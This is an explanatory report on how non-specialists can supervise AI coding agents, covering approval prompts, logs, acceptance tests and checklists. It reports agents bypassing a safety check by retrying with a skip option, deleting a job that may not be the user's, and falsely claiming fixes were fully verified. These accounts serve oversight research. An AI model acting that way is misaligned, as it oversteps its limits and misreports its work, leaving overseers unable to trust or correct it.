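Participants in an experiment know they are being watched, and many people outside the laboratory hardly check at all. Fawzy and colleagues reviewed practitioner sources on vibe coding and found 132 descriptions of whether and how people checked the AI's code. In 36% of them, people skipped testing and review. In 29% they tested or edited the code themselves, in 18% they trusted it without question, and in 10% they left the checking to the AI. In most of the rest, they pasted errors back into the tool.

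These are shares of descriptions, not of people or projects, and one article could supply several. Because the researchers were studying vibe coding, they also left out experienced developers who reviewed their code carefully and skipped nothing. The 36% fairly reflects how people write about vibe coding, but it doesn't mean that 36% of AI-written software goes unchecked.

*From Prompting to Verification* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2026), a later study by the same researchers, surveyed 162 people who vibe code, with equal numbers of non-developers, novices and professional developers. The three groups had similar opinions of the quality of AI-written code, including its weaknesses, but differed in how often they checked it. About 45% of the professionals said they always checked the code before using it, and the only people who said they never did were non-developers. The less experienced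 people also found the code harder to understand when something went wrong, and relied more on asking the AI to try again.

This suggests that warning non-specialists about the risks will not achieve much, because they already know them. They lack a checking method they can carry out. But the survey asked people to describe their own habits, and professionals may be more inclined than others to say they always check.

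Professionals in another survey were less diligent. Latif and colleagues surveyed 116 developers in Bangladesh, and only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-written code before running it. Another 45% read it but expected to miss subtle errors, and 30% skimmed it or ran it straight away. The most common check, used by 73%, was to run the code and look at the output. Only 27% tested individual parts of the program, and 21% asked a colleague to review the code.

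Developers who read the code carefully reported accepting fewer bugs. Both the reading and the bugs are self-reported, and the link may partly reflect conscientious developers doing other things right too. The survey could also understate the benefit of careful reading if careful readers find more of the bugs they accepted. Experienced developers were also much more likely to read every line, with half of those with eight or more years of experience doing so, compared with about one in ten of those with up to seven.

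Latif and colleagues also watched 14 developers build a small application and asked each of them to explain, fix or change part of it. Those who had written or deliberately read the important code went straight to the right file. Two others did the same despite having typed almost nothing; their team made its agents follow a familiar structure. Three more couldn't find the relevant code minutes after accepting it. In the wider survey, 93% said an AI had at some point solved a problem for them in a way they couldn't explain.

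Some developers accepted an agent's work for reasons that had little to do with whether it was correct. One doubted the code but kept it because throwing it away would have wasted the money spent generating it. Another approved a change after a quick skim because the agent's summary was tidy and confident and listed the unusual cases it claimed to handle. That developer could have read the code instead, but a summary like that may be most of the evidence available to someone who can't read code.

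## Does it help to approve each step or read the agent's log?

An agent's closing summary is weak evidence that its work is right, so the shop owner may want to check what the agent actually did. The owner can read each approval prompt before allowing the action while the agent is working, and read the log afterwards.

### What must a reviewer know to answer a prompt?

In March 2026, Claude Code asked by default for approval before every file change and command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. The user can allow a command, refuse it, or tell the tool not to ask again about commands of that kind.

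Suppose the agent has written the refund button and needs the owner's approval to run a command that changes the customer database. To decide sensibly, the owner has to know whether the database is staging or production, what the command will change, whether anyone can reverse the change, and whether the original request covered it. The owner can rarely learn all of this from the command's text, which may identify the database only by a string of characters and won't show whether a backup exists.

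The owner does know what they asked for, which is useful because agents often go further than the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's internal incident log. A user told an agent to "cancel my job", meaning a program running on shared computers. The agent searched the list of running jobs, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it, though it could have been a colleague's. An approval prompt would have shown a command to delete a job, as the user expected, so only a user who compared the job's name with the name of their own job would have had a reason to refuse.

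In another example, a command to release new software failed a safety check, and the agent tried again with an option that skips the check. The new command might differ from the old one by a single word. A programmer may know what the word means, but a shop owner would probably assume the agent was retrying the same command.

### How often do people refuse?

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's prompts, according to that article, and 97% according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). These figures alone don't prove that anyone was careless, because a perfectly careful reviewer would approve 97% of commands if 97% were harmless. To find out whether people read the prompts, researchers have to show them a command they should refuse.

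Anthropic reports a test of this kind with 1,053 paid testers recruited by a research company for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which would not run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

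The 5% is barely higher than the 3% of prompts that Claude Code's users refuse in ordinary work. If the testers refused harmless prompts about as often, they were hardly distinguishing dangerous commands from others by that stage. This fits what Anthropic calls approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The decline is less certain than the overall rate. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between different people. Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose when each tester would see it, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking through quickly from the start. The testers were also working in an artificial environment where they had nothing of their own to lose. A shop owner might take more care over real customers' data, but might also be less able to recognise a dangerous command.

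Anthropic had a reason to publish unflattering figures about human reviewers, because the article also announces that from 14 August 2026 most new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in "auto mode", in which an AI classifier decides whether to allow each action. But the result would be discouraging even if reviewers usually caught three times as many dangerous commands as these testers did, since they would still approve about six in ten.

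People pay more attention to plans than to commands. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A plan is in ordinary language and arrives before the work starts, when changing course takes little work. Users also reject sound plans when they have changed their minds or want something different, so the 39% isn't an error-detection rate. But it suggests that the same people who approve commands with little scrutiny will read and dispute a proposal they can understand.

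### What do experienced users do instead?

As people get used to an agent, they approve fewer of its actions one by one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns (stretches of work between instructions), compared with 5% for new users.

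Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, from approving every action to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but the figures don't show whether the interruptions caught more errors. People who keep using a coding agent for 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start.

A non-specialist probably couldn't use the same strategy. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to correct the agent or give it missing technical context. The next, at 17%, was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. A shop owner can notice a stuck agent and correct a wrong assumption about the shop's rules, but can't supply technical context.

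Many users also switch prompts off in ways that are easy to forget. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a standing rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any program written in Python or a similar language. Such a rule permits nearly everything, because a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere. At some point, 62% of users had turned off permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

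Approval prompts might work better if they were rare. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents through Anthropic's programming interface, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If a tool asked for approval only for those, a person would see about eight prompts per thousand actions and could give each one some thought. But irreversible actions can be hard to identify. Claude classified the actions in Anthropic's sample, often with little information about the surrounding system, and the agent at PocketOS wrongly predicted that its deletion would affect only staging.

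Auto mode partly does this. The tool goes back to asking the user only after the classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, although the agent can also ask for permission after a single block. Such a prompt probably deserves more attention than a routine one. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production themselves, but its own experiment suggests that this helps little if they click through prompts at the usual speed.

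### Does oversight wear down the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues see approval fatigue as part of a larger problem, which they sum up as "oversight degrades the overseer". To supervise an agent well, a person has to understand the work, keep track of what the agent is doing and notice when something looks odd. People learn to do this largely by doing the work themselves. Once an agent does it, they get less practice, and the more reliable the agent is, the less often they have to step in. They are then badly prepared when a serious error occurs. Lisanne Bainbridge described this effect in 1983 and called it an irony of automation.

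The argument implies that changing the number of prompts alone can't solve the problem. People approve out of habit when there are too many prompts, but if there are too few, they lose track of what is happening and no longer have the context to answer the rare prompt they get.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers train and evaluate agents partly by whether users approve of the results. A tired user is likely to approve a plan that is confident, simple and quick to skim. If developers count that approval as a success, training will favour such plans, which encourage the next user to skim too. Mitchell and colleagues argue that this could happen but do not report a system in which it has.

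There is better evidence that checking is tiring than that it destroys skill. *When Help Hurts*, CHI 2026 map's review of a paper by Fan, Liu, Pan and Zhang, describes an experiment in which 60 people did three Python tasks with different forms of AI help or none. The help made people faster and more accurate and lowered their workload. But stress and fatigue rose from task to task, and the burden of checking partly explained this. The researchers estimated that burden from signs such as failed runs, pauses and repeated rewriting.

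*Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased workload when people had to understand existing code. They still had to make sense of the code, and also had to compare it with what the AI told them. The extra effort was about the same for short and long pieces of code, and familiarity with the programming language didn't reduce it. The two studies differ on whether AI help lowers the immediate workload, perhaps because writing code and understanding it are different tasks. Both suggest that checking an AI is itself work, though neither tested approval prompts.

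Evidence about lost skill is more indirect. *The Impact of AI Coding Assistants on Software Engineering* (2026) surveyed developers at two points in time. The developers described moving from doing the work to supervising it, and by the second survey, one developer called AI assistants "my first source of information". Habits like these give people less practice at working things out, but the responses don't measure whether anyone became worse at it.

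Relying on an agent could weaken the shop owner's knowledge of the shop, even though the owner has no programming skill to lose. Someone who does the monthly accounts by hand knows roughly what refunds usually come to and will notice when the figure doubles. If an agent takes over the accounts too, the owner may gradually lose this sense of what is normal, which is one of the few ways a non-specialist can spot an error.

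### What could keep a reviewer alert?

Mitchell and colleagues propose remedies for the developers who build agents and the organisations that use them. The most relevant are:

- Reviewers record their own answer before they see the agent's, a precaution that the grading experiment with Greek teachers also supports.
- The agent completes a meaningful unit of work and presents all its changes together, so that the reviewer can judge related actions as a whole.
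- Before a consequential action, the tool requires an explicit check, and it may offer several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. It might also ask the reviewer what assumption the approval depends on.
- An organisation plants known errors in the agent's output. If reviewers miss them, it gives them a break, other duties or more training.
- Reviewers take compulsory breaks, share long tasks in shifts, and regularly do the underlying work without AI.
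- The reviewer is someone who doesn't benefit from approving the work.

A company could adopt all of these measures, but someone working alone can adopt only some. The shop owner has no colleague to share shifts with and benefits directly when the button is finished. The owner can write down expected results, take breaks and occasionally do the accounts by hand.

The remedies also have drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that measuring how long employees spend on each review is a form of workplace surveillance, and that people may change how they work to get better numbers. Users may also dislike a tool that makes them think harder. The proposals mostly adapt research on other kinds of automation, and the paper doesn't test whether they help people catch more of an agent's errors.

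Mitchell and colleagues respond to the view that the effects are modest and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They also cite brain recordings that showed weaker connectivity in people who wrote essays with AI, but writing an essay is very different from approving a command. Experienced users do interrupt agents more often, which gives some support to the idea that people adapt.

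Nobody has yet shown that oversight will become unnecessary as developers get better at making AI do what people want, though some argue it will. A system flexible enough to serve many people will sometimes fail because they want different things. Training on users' approval is also unreliable if they approve without looking. The problem of differing wishes seems the most relevant to the shop owner, because a better model might never skip a safety check but still couldn't know whether this shop refunds postage unless somebody told it.

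The remaining objection is that people miss errors because their tools are poor, and that clearer explanations and richer logs would fix this. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, but they point out that explanations can be wrong, can steer a reader towards the agent's answer, and require attention, which declines as people use agents for a long time. Researchers can test the objection by improving the log and counting the errors that people find.

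### What do people miss in a log?

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The participants all had some familiarity with agents and used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft system in which an agent works in a web browser. Its log lists the plan, every action and a summary of each group of actions, next to screenshots of the pages the agent visited.

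The first study looked at how people check an agent's work with this log. Participants gave the agent three tasks at once, because people often want to do something else while an agent works. They could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again, but the final result was still wrong in one of nine completed attempts to put a pizza in an online basket, five of ten attempts to collect a site's tuna appetisers, and ten of twelve attempts to work out what a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

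The aquarium errors show that an agent's estimates and assumptions are easily lost in a log. In six attempts the agent couldn't find the child's ticket price and estimated it. Half of the affected participants noticed, but none of those who noticed got the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington state, which affected the price. Only two people noticed this assumption. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment. The agent made both choices on the aquarium's website, after the planning stage.

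In the one failed pizza order, the participant had added garlic puffs and fries. The participant read in the log that the basket held three items and believed it, but the basket in the browser held only two. The log contained the agent's claim, and the quickest reliable check was to look at the basket itself.

Participants complained that the log was long, repetitive and hard to return to after a break. Many looked mainly at the final answer and opened the log only if the answer seemed odd. Some had doubts but didn't pursue them. One noticed that the agent wasn't using the official website, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway.

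Less technical people may find agents even harder to follow. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) watched 31 people use a commercial agent, either Operator or Manus. The participants used chatbots often but had never used this kind of agent. Each tried two of three tasks: planning a holiday, making slides for a talk, and deciding how to spend $2,000 on their own development.

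Most managed the tasks, which the researchers had deliberately kept simple, and they were generally impressed. They also ran into five kinds of difficulty:

- The agents' abilities didn't match what people expected of them.
- The agents behaved as if they already had the user's trust, without having given grounds for it.
- They didn't adapt to the different ways in which people like to work with others.
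- They produced an overwhelming amount of communication.
- They were poor at monitoring their own work and recognising its limits, which made it hard to work with them productively.

Shome and colleagues don't report how often users caught errors, because their findings concern usability and a holiday plan has no single correct answer. But the difficulties they found also matter for supervision. A user who misjudges what an agent can do won't know where to look for mistakes, and one already overwhelmed by messages is unlikely to benefit from a more detailed log.

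### Why does a reasonable process mislead?

If full logs are too long, shorter summaries might help. In their second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues compared three summary designs. Participants saw a question, the agent's answer and one of the summaries, and judged whether the answer was correct. They could also read the full log.

The flowchart showed the agent's main steps as connected boxes. The citation summary briefly explained the answer and linked each claim to a screenshot. The specification summary listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each one the agent had met. It then listed the agent's assumptions. For a question about museum membership, the agent might assume that the family never brings guests.

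| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 7.1 minutes |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 4.9 minutes |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 9.0 minutes |

The ranking is only suggestive. Each design had its own three questions, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so some of the difference may come from easier questions. People also spent the most time with the specification and went back to the full log most often when using it.

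Participants who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process seemed reasonable, and one thought they might have followed a similar process themselves. Comparing the agent's steps with the steps you would take can expose a missing one. One participant noticed that the agent had never checked whether a review's author had a child, which the question required. But the comparison can't reveal that the agent carried out a step badly.

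In the aquarium task, a sensible person would look up the ticket prices, multiply them by four visits and compare the total with the price of the passes. A flowchart of the agent's work would contain the same steps, but it wouldn't show that the agent guessed the child's price in the first one. Similarly, a summary of the refund code might read "find the order, look up the amount, send the refund". That summary would fit correct code just as well as code that looks up the price before the voucher was applied.

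Showing people evidence can also mislead them. One participant accepted a wrong answer because the summary showed the information they would have used themselves. Others believed they had checked everything when they had skipped some screenshots.

### A better display with the same number of missed errors

For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full log. Clicking a requirement or an assumption took the reader to the relevant line and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if it was unknown whether it had, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the standard log and four with the new display. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

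Overall accuracy was 73% with the standard log and 77% with the new display, a difference of two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers, or 54%, with either display. The improvement came entirely from fewer false alarms, which fell from two in 24 correct answers to none. Participants who correctly identified a wrong answer took an average of 230 seconds with the new display, down from 271.

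The new display also made people more confident when they were mistaken. On a scale from 1 to 7, their average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted was 3.6 with the standard log and 4.8 with the new display. For the right answers they accepted, it was 5.1 with the log and 4.7 with the new display. Reviewers using the log could therefore have treated doubt as a reason to look again, but those using the new display were about equally confident in right and wrong answers. There were only 11 missed errors with each display, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.

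The ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers wrote the lists by hand, but based them on what the agent reported. If the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the display showed a green tick, and anyone who relied on the tick was accepting the agent's own claim in a more persuasive form. One participant said that a tick looked 100% confident.

The assumptions were more useful, because they let people see choices that the agent would otherwise have made silently. Participants also wanted to know what the agent had looked for and failed to find. A shop owner can ask an agent for both after any task. The owner is qualified to dispute an answer such as "I assumed that refunds exclude postage". The agent may leave some assumptions out, though, and two participants suspected this when the list was very short.

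The participants could use a browser during the test, and many did the task again themselves. Redoing the task may have helped them equally with both displays and hidden a benefit of the new one. Several said they wouldn't make that effort in everyday life. A shop owner can repeat a price comparison but can't rewrite the refund code, and none of these studies involved reviewing software. The 54% is therefore a poor estimate of how many coding errors the owner would find by reading a log.

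### Logs are more useful once something has gone wrong

A log can also help explain a failure that somebody has already noticed. Joshi (2026), in *XAI for Coding Agent Failures*, tested this with ten software developers and ten people from product management, design and data annotation. Each person studied three failed runs by a coding agent and tried to identify the cause of each failure. For one run they had only the raw log, and for another they also had an explanation from a general AI chatbot of their choice. For the third they had a structured report with a diagram of the agent's steps, an account of the cause and suggested fixes.

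| Non-technical participants | Raw log | Log with chatbot's explanation | Structured report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified the cause | 18% | 52% | 76% |
| Average time | 12.8 minutes | 7.1 minutes | 4.2 minutes |
| Confidence (1 to 7) | 2.1 | 4.2 | 5.6 |

The non-technical participants did much better with the structured report than the developers did with a raw log (42%). Even an explanation from an ordinary chatbot nearly tripled the non-technical participants' accuracy, and a shop owner can get one by pasting the log into a chatbot.

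These are large gains from a small study, and there are reasons to expect less in practice. Joshi designed the reports that participants compared with the alternatives. The system behind them chose the right category for 26 of 32 failures, so a reader would sometimes get a clear account of the wrong cause. The failures were also fairly simple. In 18 of the 32, the agent used up its allowed attempts without making progress, partly because the experiment deliberately set low limits. The paper's counts are also inconsistent, as its table lists one planning failure but its discussion gives their share as 43.8%.

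More importantly, participants knew that every run had failed and had to find out why, whereas an owner with a silent defect doesn't know that anything is wrong. If a customer complains that a refund was too large, the owner can give the log to a chatbot and ask where the amount came from. Before the complaint, the refund button appears to work, so the owner doesn't know what to look for in a log that is thousands of words long.

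## What can a reviewer test without reading code?

The shop owner can look for defects by using the product and comparing its behaviour with the specification, the written statement of what the finished work must do. This is called an acceptance test. Unlike someone simply trying the product out, the owner knows the right answer beforehand. Latif and colleagues, summarising earlier research, write that without a known right answer, people convince themselves the output is correct because they can't prove otherwise.

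### Turning a requirement into a test

One of the six jobs in the seeded-defect experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues was to add up each member's charges. Approved charges count towards the total, refunds reduce it, and cancelled charges have no effect. The agent's code treated refunds as cancellations, so refunds did not reduce the total.

A refund must reduce the total by the amount refunded. To test this requirement, a reviewer needs a case simple enough to work out by hand. Suppose a member has an approved charge of €50 and then a refund of €50. The total should be zero, but the faulty code leaves it at €50.

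| Trial entries | Correct total | Total from the faulty code |
|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of €50 | €50 | €50 |
| An approved charge of €50 and a cancelled charge of €20 | €50 | €50 |
| An approved charge of €50 and a refund of €50 | €0 | €50 |

The code handles cancelled charges correctly but wrongly treats refunds the same way. Only a case where a refund and a cancellation should give different totals will expose the error. Testing a cancelled charge is sensible but won't reveal it. Rerunning the supplied example may not help either, because an example without a refund will always give the correct total.

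For each rule, the owner can ask what the product would do if it ignored the rule, and choose a test case where following the rule would give a different result. The owner can also check the total after each step, because software that lost both entries would still end at zero. The total should be €50 before the owner enters the refund. A refund of €20 should leave €30, so this test would catch code that clears the whole balance after any refund.

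The same method works for the other defects in the experiment. For each one, the table lists a test that reveals it and the number of participants who repaired it.

| Requirement | Test that reveals the defect | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room, but keep back-to-back classes separate | One class ends at 10:00 and the next starts at 10:00 | 1 of 12 |
| List each member once in every class they attend | One member attends two classes | 3 of 12 |
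| Show each machine's most recent status | Two readings for one machine, tried in both orders | 4 of 12 |
| Place members on the waiting list by their earliest request | Enter a member's earlier request after their later one | 5 of 11 |
| Treat "HIIT" and "hiit" as the same label | Enter both spellings | 6 of 12 |
| Subtract refunds from the total | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

The owner can create these cases through the product, or ask the agent to add trial records to staging and then check that they are there.

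Non-specialists seem willing to work this way. In Fawzy and colleagues' survey of 162 vibe coders, non-developers agreed about as strongly as professionals that they define tests or other checks before or while instructing the AI. The survey didn't examine the quality of those checks, and the experiment suggests that the hard part is choosing a case that would reveal an error.

### Other useful tests and what they miss

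**Boundary and empty inputs.** If a shop accepts refunds for thirty days, its owner can try orders that are 29, 30 and 31 days old, then leave the refund amount blank or enter zero. To judge the results, the owner has to decide whether day 30 counts. These tests reveal limits that are off by one and missing checks on what people type, but they won't reveal an error that depends on a combination of ordinary conditions, such as a refund on an order with a voucher.

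**Repeated and interrupted actions.** The owner can press the refund button twice, reload the page halfway through, or close the browser and come back. Each time, the system should issue one refund and record it once. These tests can reveal double payments and half-finished changes, such as an order marked as refunded when no money has moved. They can't reproduce every timing problem. For example, the owner can't easily make the payment company send the same confirmation twice.

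Before an agent deletes a shop's trial orders, the owner can write down how many orders, customers and refunds the shop has and how many orders should disappear, then count again afterward. If 214 orders are gone instead of 12, the mistake is obvious. Comparing counts reveals lost or duplicated records but misses records whose contents have changed. Comparing total sales as well will catch some of those, though two errors can cancel out.

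A reviewer can cause failures on purpose by entering a wrong password, using a test card that the payment company will decline, or disconnecting from the internet while saving. The product should reject the action or report an error. If it reports success instead, the code may be hiding failures.

Entering a wrong password can reveal a serious defect that a test with the right password would miss. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) audited 200 publicly available vibe-coded apps. One of them never checked the password and logged people in with only an email address. The agent had left a note in the code to add the check later.

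Some failures are hard to cause on purpose. The owner can't switch off the exchange-rate service that the sales page relies on, but the agent could make staging behave as if the service were down. That would test how the page responds to a simulated failure, which may differ from a real one.

**Comparison with an independent source.** The owner can compare the sales page with the payment company's records, or work out ten orders by hand. This is the best way for a non-specialist to find invented data and wrong totals. The source has to be independent because a spreadsheet exported from the shop's database will match the sales page even if both contain the same mistake. Matching totals also will not reveal that the shop has credited a payment to the wrong customer.

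### The second-account test

To check whether customers can see each other's data, the owner needs two trial accounts, say Anna's and Ben's. The owner logs in to each account in a different browser, because two windows of the same browser may share a login, and places an order from each. The owner then copies the address of Anna's order page and opens it in Ben's browser. The site should deny access. If Anna's order appears, other customers can probably read each other's orders too.

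The owner should repeat the test without logging in, and repeat it on every page that shows or changes personal data. If Ben can open Anna's order, the owner should also check whether Ben can cancel or refund it.

CISA's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse* (2023), a joint warning by US and Australian government agencies, calls this flaw an insecure direct object reference. A visitor sends a request containing another user's identifier, and the site carries it out without properly checking whether the visitor has permission. The visitor may be able to read, change or delete the other user's data.

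In *403 Forbidden?*, El Hajj Chehade, Hantke and Stock used pairs of accounts to find such flaws on live websites. They registered two accounts on each site and used software to perform the same actions in both, then swap the identifiers in the two accounts' requests. They successfully tested 100 sites and found 19 exploitable flaws on seven of them. Because they swapped identifiers only between their own accounts, they didn't expose strangers' data. The owner should likewise use only trial accounts, and test only their own shop.

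El Hajj Chehade and colleagues note that even a layperson can change some identifiers by editing the address in the browser. Other identifiers are in requests that a page sends in the background, as in the Lovable-built apps that exposed customer records. Pasting an address into Ben's browser won't test those requests. The researchers' software identified 584 types of request that might depend on access rules, and only about 3% were exploitable, so a person who tries a handful of pages could easily miss one that leaks.

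If one page refuses access, that is also weak evidence that the others will. In one app that Deng and colleagues examined, the agent added an access check to a new part of the app but left 11 older functions without it. Someone who tested only the new part would have concluded that the check worked.

### Testing a school-trips app

The primary-education professor who had Google's tool build an app for managing school trips also tested it, and two papers describe how. The app's specification, which was mostly her work, included the rules that pupils must be at least six when they enrol and can't have been born before a certain year. According to *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study*, the tool built the app in about seven minutes, and testing it took more than 24 hours.

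Her co-author, a developer, tested the database design, the queries and the backup file, while she tested how the app behaved. Using the app revealed several errors:

- The calendar refused birth dates that were too early, but the app accepted any date typed by hand, even one in the future.
- A pupil's displayed age didn't change when somebody corrected the birth date.
- The app accepted the same trip twice, with the same class, destination and day.
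- It allowed a 2025 class to take a trip in 2030, or in the year 1.
- In one financial table, the headings were one column out of line with the figures.

The birth-date error appeared only because the testers entered the same information in two ways. The duplicate and misdated trips exposed gaps in the specification, which mentioned neither. A rule against duplicate trips had been deliberately left out to see whether the tool would add one itself.

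In *Recursively Testing and Vibe Debugging a Google AI Studio Generated Vibe-Coded Database*, Mancas and Mancas (2026) write that when they reported the errors to the tool, it replied that it had fully implemented and verified all their requests. They repeated the tests and found that they could still type in any birth date, including one in the year 1. The second repair fixed this. The first new version also produced backup files that Microsoft Access, the database program they were meant for, couldn't open. A non-specialist can check a backup by trying to open or restore it.

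After three rounds of repairs, the authors retested the whole app in case a repair had broken something else, and found no new errors. That final test took more than 20 hours, and testing and debugging took more than 56 hours in total. The professor contributed about 80% of the team's effort.

The developer found one serious risk by reading a file that the app exported. The tool had set up the database so that deleting a record would also delete everything linked to it. Deleting a county would remove its schools, their classes and all those classes' trips, potentially hundreds of records. Nobody had asked for this, and the tool hadn't mentioned it in the first two versions. A non-specialist could test for this by deleting a trial county and counting the schools before and after, but would have to think of it.

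Neither paper reports any tests of who else could open the data, or of how the app performed with many people using it at once. The specification was for a single-user app, but the authors published it online so that several people could test it, and later shared it with colleagues. Access matters because the app is meant to hold children's names and birth dates.

The people who called the final app bug-free had built and tested it themselves. The two papers cover one app, one tool and one non-programmer, who worked with a developer. The tool ran Gemini 3.8 Flash, which had a high cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests, so a better model might have needed fewer rounds of repair.

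### Can the agent write the tests?

An owner without 56 hours to spare might ask the agent to write and run the tests, which makes them easy to repeat. But in their paper on the neglect of users in coding-agent research, Wang and colleagues argue that having the agent write tests moves the work of checking from the code to the tests without reducing it.

Some researchers hope that tests and assertions will be easier to review than code because they are shorter. Kaufman and Murali examined that assumption in the experiment where programmers recognised only 49% of wrong assertions. One function in the experiment had to report whether any two numbers in a list were closer together than a given distance. The paper describes a reasonable-looking assertion that an AI wrote for this function. It requires that if the function answers yes, the list contains two different numbers that are close enough.

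This assertion can reject a correct answer because it ignores pairs of equal numbers. If the list contains the number 5 twice, for example, the two entries are no distance apart, so the correct output is yes. The assertion also checks nothing when the output is no, so a function that always returned no would pass. For this function, only 18% of the programmers who saw a wrong assertion recognised that it was wrong.

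The shop's tests could have the same weakness. For example, software that never sends refunds would pass a test that checks whether every refund is no larger than the payment.

The researchers also asked ten more people, mostly professional programmers, to think aloud while judging assertions. Assertions tended to be easier to judge when people could compare them with the requirements one condition at a time. One participant, for example, noticed that an assertion didn't require the inputs to be whole numbers. People judged wrongly in seven of the 12 cases where they relied on intuition. In the main experiment, people took an average of 123 seconds when they correctly identified a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one.

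The owner can make a similar comparison by asking the agent to list each test in plain language, with the starting situation, the action and the expected result. The owner then marks which test covers each rule in the specification, which makes any rule without a test easy to spot. The agent's description may not match the test it wrote, so the owner should also work out the expected results for some cases independently and try those cases by hand.

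The owner can also have the agent switch off one rule on staging, such as the limit on refund amounts, and run the tests again. Before the tests run, the owner should use the product to confirm that the rule is off. If all the tests still pass, they probably don't test that rule.

### What using the product cannot show

Software that works correctly can still be insecure, so a reviewer who tests only whether it works can miss security flaws. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reports that more than 70% of the agent-written code that worked correctly in its benchmark had vulnerabilities an attacker could exploit, though that figure may be out of date for current models. *SecureVibe* (2026) lists missing permission checks and unsafe handling of input among the flaws that functional tests can miss.

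Deng and colleagues found at least one vulnerability in 91% of their 200 apps. They rated about two thirds of the 1,186 vulnerabilities as high or critical. Access-control flaws affected 64% of the apps, and 54% had injection flaws, which let an attacker insert commands through something like a search box. More than half of the vulnerabilities were in code that runs on the server, where users can't see it.

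AI tools found the candidate vulnerabilities, and two of the researchers had to agree that each one was exploitable. The sample contained only web apps with publicly available code, made with Claude Code or Lovable, so the rate may differ for private business software. Even so, a shop that passes all the owner's tests could easily have a serious flaw.

A non-specialist could find a few of these flaws, such as the login that ignored passwords. Others don't affect normal use. One app used the browser to store the keys to users' accounts on another service, scrambled in a way that was easy to decode. The app would have worked the same if the keys had been properly protected. To find injection flaws, the owner would have to know what an attacker might type, and even if a few attempts did no harm, others still might.

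An owner testing the shop alone can't see how it will perform when 500 customers arrive for a sale. The owner can use two browsers to try to buy the last jacket from two accounts at once, but some conflicts between orders happen only under heavy traffic. An agent can simulate many visitors on a staging copy of the shop and report a result the owner can understand, such as "pages took nine seconds to load". The owner will find it harder to judge whether the simulated visitors behaved like real customers, or whether the staging system is as powerful as the live one.

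**Upkeep.** Software can work correctly and still be hard to change. Fawzy and colleagues cite a study of open-source projects that began using a coding agent. Development sped up at first, but the code became more complex and triggered more warnings from automated checks. These problems persisted, and their build-up was associated with slower development later.

Repeating all the old tests after every change gives the shop owner some indication of whether the software has become hard to change safely. If adding discount codes keeps breaking refunds, it probably has, though by then the shop already depends on it.

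## Which checklists help, and what should they contain?

Many tests a shop owner could run are easy to do but hard to think of. Few owners would think of opening one customer's order from another customer's account, for example. A checklist can suggest such tests at the right moment and keep the owner from forgetting a familiar step on a busy day.

A checklist can't give the owner the knowledge to judge the answers to its questions. "Does the site store passwords securely?" is a sensible item, but an owner who doesn't know what secure storage involves can only guess or ask the agent.

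### What have experiments with checklists found?

The clearest experiment involved people who already had much of the necessary knowledge. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) asked 150 people to review 160 lines of code for registering users on a website. Most were software engineers, and 71% had at least three years of professional experience. The code had two security flaws. When a database request failed, it wrote the user's email address and readable password to an error log. It also scrambled stored passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break quickly.

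The researchers randomly divided the reviewers into four groups. One group simply reviewed the code. The researchers told the other three to look for security problems, and also gave two of them a checklist. One checklist had 22 items, adapted from a list of 78 by OWASP, a foundation for software security. The other had seven, all relevant to this code. Both included items that pointed towards the two flaws.

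| Group | Reviewers | Found the password in the log | Found the weak scrambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security instruction | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Security instruction | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| Instruction and 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| Instruction and 7-item checklist | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

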